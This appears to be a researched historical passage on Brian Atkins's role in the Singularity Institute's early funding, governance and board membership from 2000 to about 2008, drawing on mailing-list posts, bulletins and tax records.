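Later that October, members of the list were discussing donations to the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky had argued that a dollar given there did far more good than one given to an ordinary charity. He supposed that the institute would spend $1 million in total before the Singularity, and that this would contribute 0.01 percent to a good outcome. With about six billion people alive, that equals 600,000 lives, or six for every ten dollars. He got the same result by supposing instead that the institute brought the Singularity four days closer, since about 150,000 people died every day.

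Samantha Atkins, a list member (not the Institute's co-founder Sabine Atkins), objected that it was not at all clear the Singularity would be good. She argued that it might destroy billions of lives, so racing towards it was not enough.

Brian Atkins answered on 24 October that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity, "he means a friendly one". This clarified what Yudkowsky was counting but did not address her objection, which was about how likely a friendly Singularity was. The answer matters most for the second calculation. If an unfriendly Singularity would kill everyone, and hurrying lowered the chance of a friendly one by a hundredth of a percentage point, 600,000 more people would die on average, which would cancel the gain from reaching it four days sooner.

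He then argued more convincingly that the Extropy Institute made a friendly outcome more likely by getting people to discuss the problem, and that without such discussions AI researchers would do "clueless stuff". He admitted that they did so anyway, but thought that some were starting to recognise the problem. He was defending an organisation other than his own, and his argument was a reason to value it even for someone who did not want to speed anything up.

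### A quarrel in 2001

Atkins was less patient with John Marlow. On 28 April 2001, less than three weeks after the Institute began accepting public donations, he called Marlow a troll and said he would filter out his messages. Marlow replied that Atkins's title was perhaps the most disturbing thing he had seen on the list.

Sabine Atkins (2001) answered him in *jm and his worries*, also under the Institute's name. She wrote that people like Marlow were the reason "we want to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", so that each side could live in its own bubble, and that Brian was friendly but did not turn the other cheek. She may well have been joking, but it was a poor reply from an institute that was asking the public to trust it to design a friendly superintelligence.

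### The end of the Atkinses' funding

In November 2002 Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer support the Institute "materially", for financial reasons. They would stay on the board, and he stressed that they still thought the Institute was well worth helping. Yudkowsky (2002) quoted the announcement in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* and explained what it meant for him.

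It meant he had lost his pay. The couple had been funding his research fellowship, worth $24,000 a year, and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. He estimated that he would need about $32,000 a year to replace both, which puts the housing and any other benefits at roughly $8,000 a year. If the arrangement ran on the same terms from August 2000 to October 2002, it was worth about $72,000. That total excludes any other bills the couple may have paid.

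The message also helps explain the statement on the Institute's tax returns, reported by Reinhart, that no public funds went into Yudkowsky's grants. Because Yudkowsky was both a director and a fellow, the Institute had a voluntary policy of paying him only from gifts donors had set aside for the fellowship. The statement probably meant that his pay did not come from general donations. It does not imply that the Atkinses were still paying him in 2003 and 2004.

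Atkins told supporters that the change should not affect the Institute's plans or the donations in its main fund. Those donations were unaffected, but the fellowship paid for most of the Institute's research. An earlier major donor had given enough for another four months. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings and then, if no new donor came forward, look for a job that left him some energy for the work. He said he would regard that as a failure, because he could not realistically do the work part-time.

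He thought new funding would most likely come from an individual. In his view, most large foundations had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and relied on committees whose members feared looking foolish to one another.

### New management and new donors

The Institute was still short of money when it announced Tyler Emerson as executive director on 4 March 2004. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, described his job as guiding the Institute, with a focus on management, marketing and fundraising. In the same bulletin, the Institute asked major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. One donor had so far pledged $2,000.

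The donors it listed for March and April gave about $9,200 in total, if the monthly donors paid in both months. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 of that. Neither of the Atkinses is on the list, which fits their 2002 announcement.

The Institute had also become more cautious about building AI. It stated in the bulletin that it would not start a project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. It hoped to finish a formal theory of Friendliness first. This was close to what Leitl had asked of Atkins and Yudkowsky in 2000, although no known source connects the policy to that argument or records what Atkins thought of it.

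On 2 February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations made between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and donors gave enough for him to match the full amount. Thiel's share alone would have paid for the old $24,000 fellowship for more than four years. He joined the Institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006.

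The Institute could now afford to hold conferences, which Atkins had left to others in 2000 as part of John Smart's "other stuff". It held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. By 2007 it was receiving large gifts from several people, including, by Reinhart's figures, $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell that year.

No known account of the hiring, the move or Thiel's gift mentions Atkins. He was on the board before and after these changes, so he was probably a director throughout, and a nonprofit's board would normally approve a new executive director and a move across the country. The board's minutes might show whether he proposed any of these changes or only voted for them.

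### His years on the board

The latest known listing of Atkins as a director is in the Institute's *Master Document*, an internal planning draft dated 9 January 2008 that someone later posted in an online comment. It lists five directors: Brian and Sabine Atkins, Emerson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Michael Raimondi. Yudkowsky, the other co-founder, appears only as a research fellow. If the draft is right, the Atkinses were still on the board after they had stopped paying for the Institute.

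According to the draft, the Institute had a balance of $568,842, compared with about $32,450 at the end of 2004. The board was now responsible for a planned budget of about $391,000 a year and a team of nine.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the officers and directors named in the tax returns for 2014 to 2024, and Atkins is not among them. A return has to name everyone who served as a director at any time in the year, so he must have left between January 2008 and the end of 2013.

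| Date | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Co-incorporator | The Institute's account of its founding |
| September 2000 | Director | His signature on the Extropians' list |
| April 2001 | Director | His signature, as quoted by Marlow |
| November 2002 | Member of the board | His own announcement |
| January 2008 | One of five directors | *Master Document* |
| 2014 to 2024 | Not listed | Tax returns, as given by ProPublica |

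The returns for 2008 to 2013 should narrow Atkins's departure down to a year. Emerson left early in 2009 and Michael Vassar became president that February, so the board may have changed then, but nothing connects Atkins's departure to either event. Evans, the main donor of spring 2004, later chaired the board.

No known public role or statement on AI after January 2008 can be tied to Atkins. His email address and the Institute's name identify him in the old mailing-list posts, but his name is common, so a later mention of a Brian Atkins without such a link could easily refer to somebody else. His last dated statement about the Institute cited here is from November 2002. The most promising place to look for later ones is the archive of SL4, where Emerson was still posting the Institute's news in 2004.
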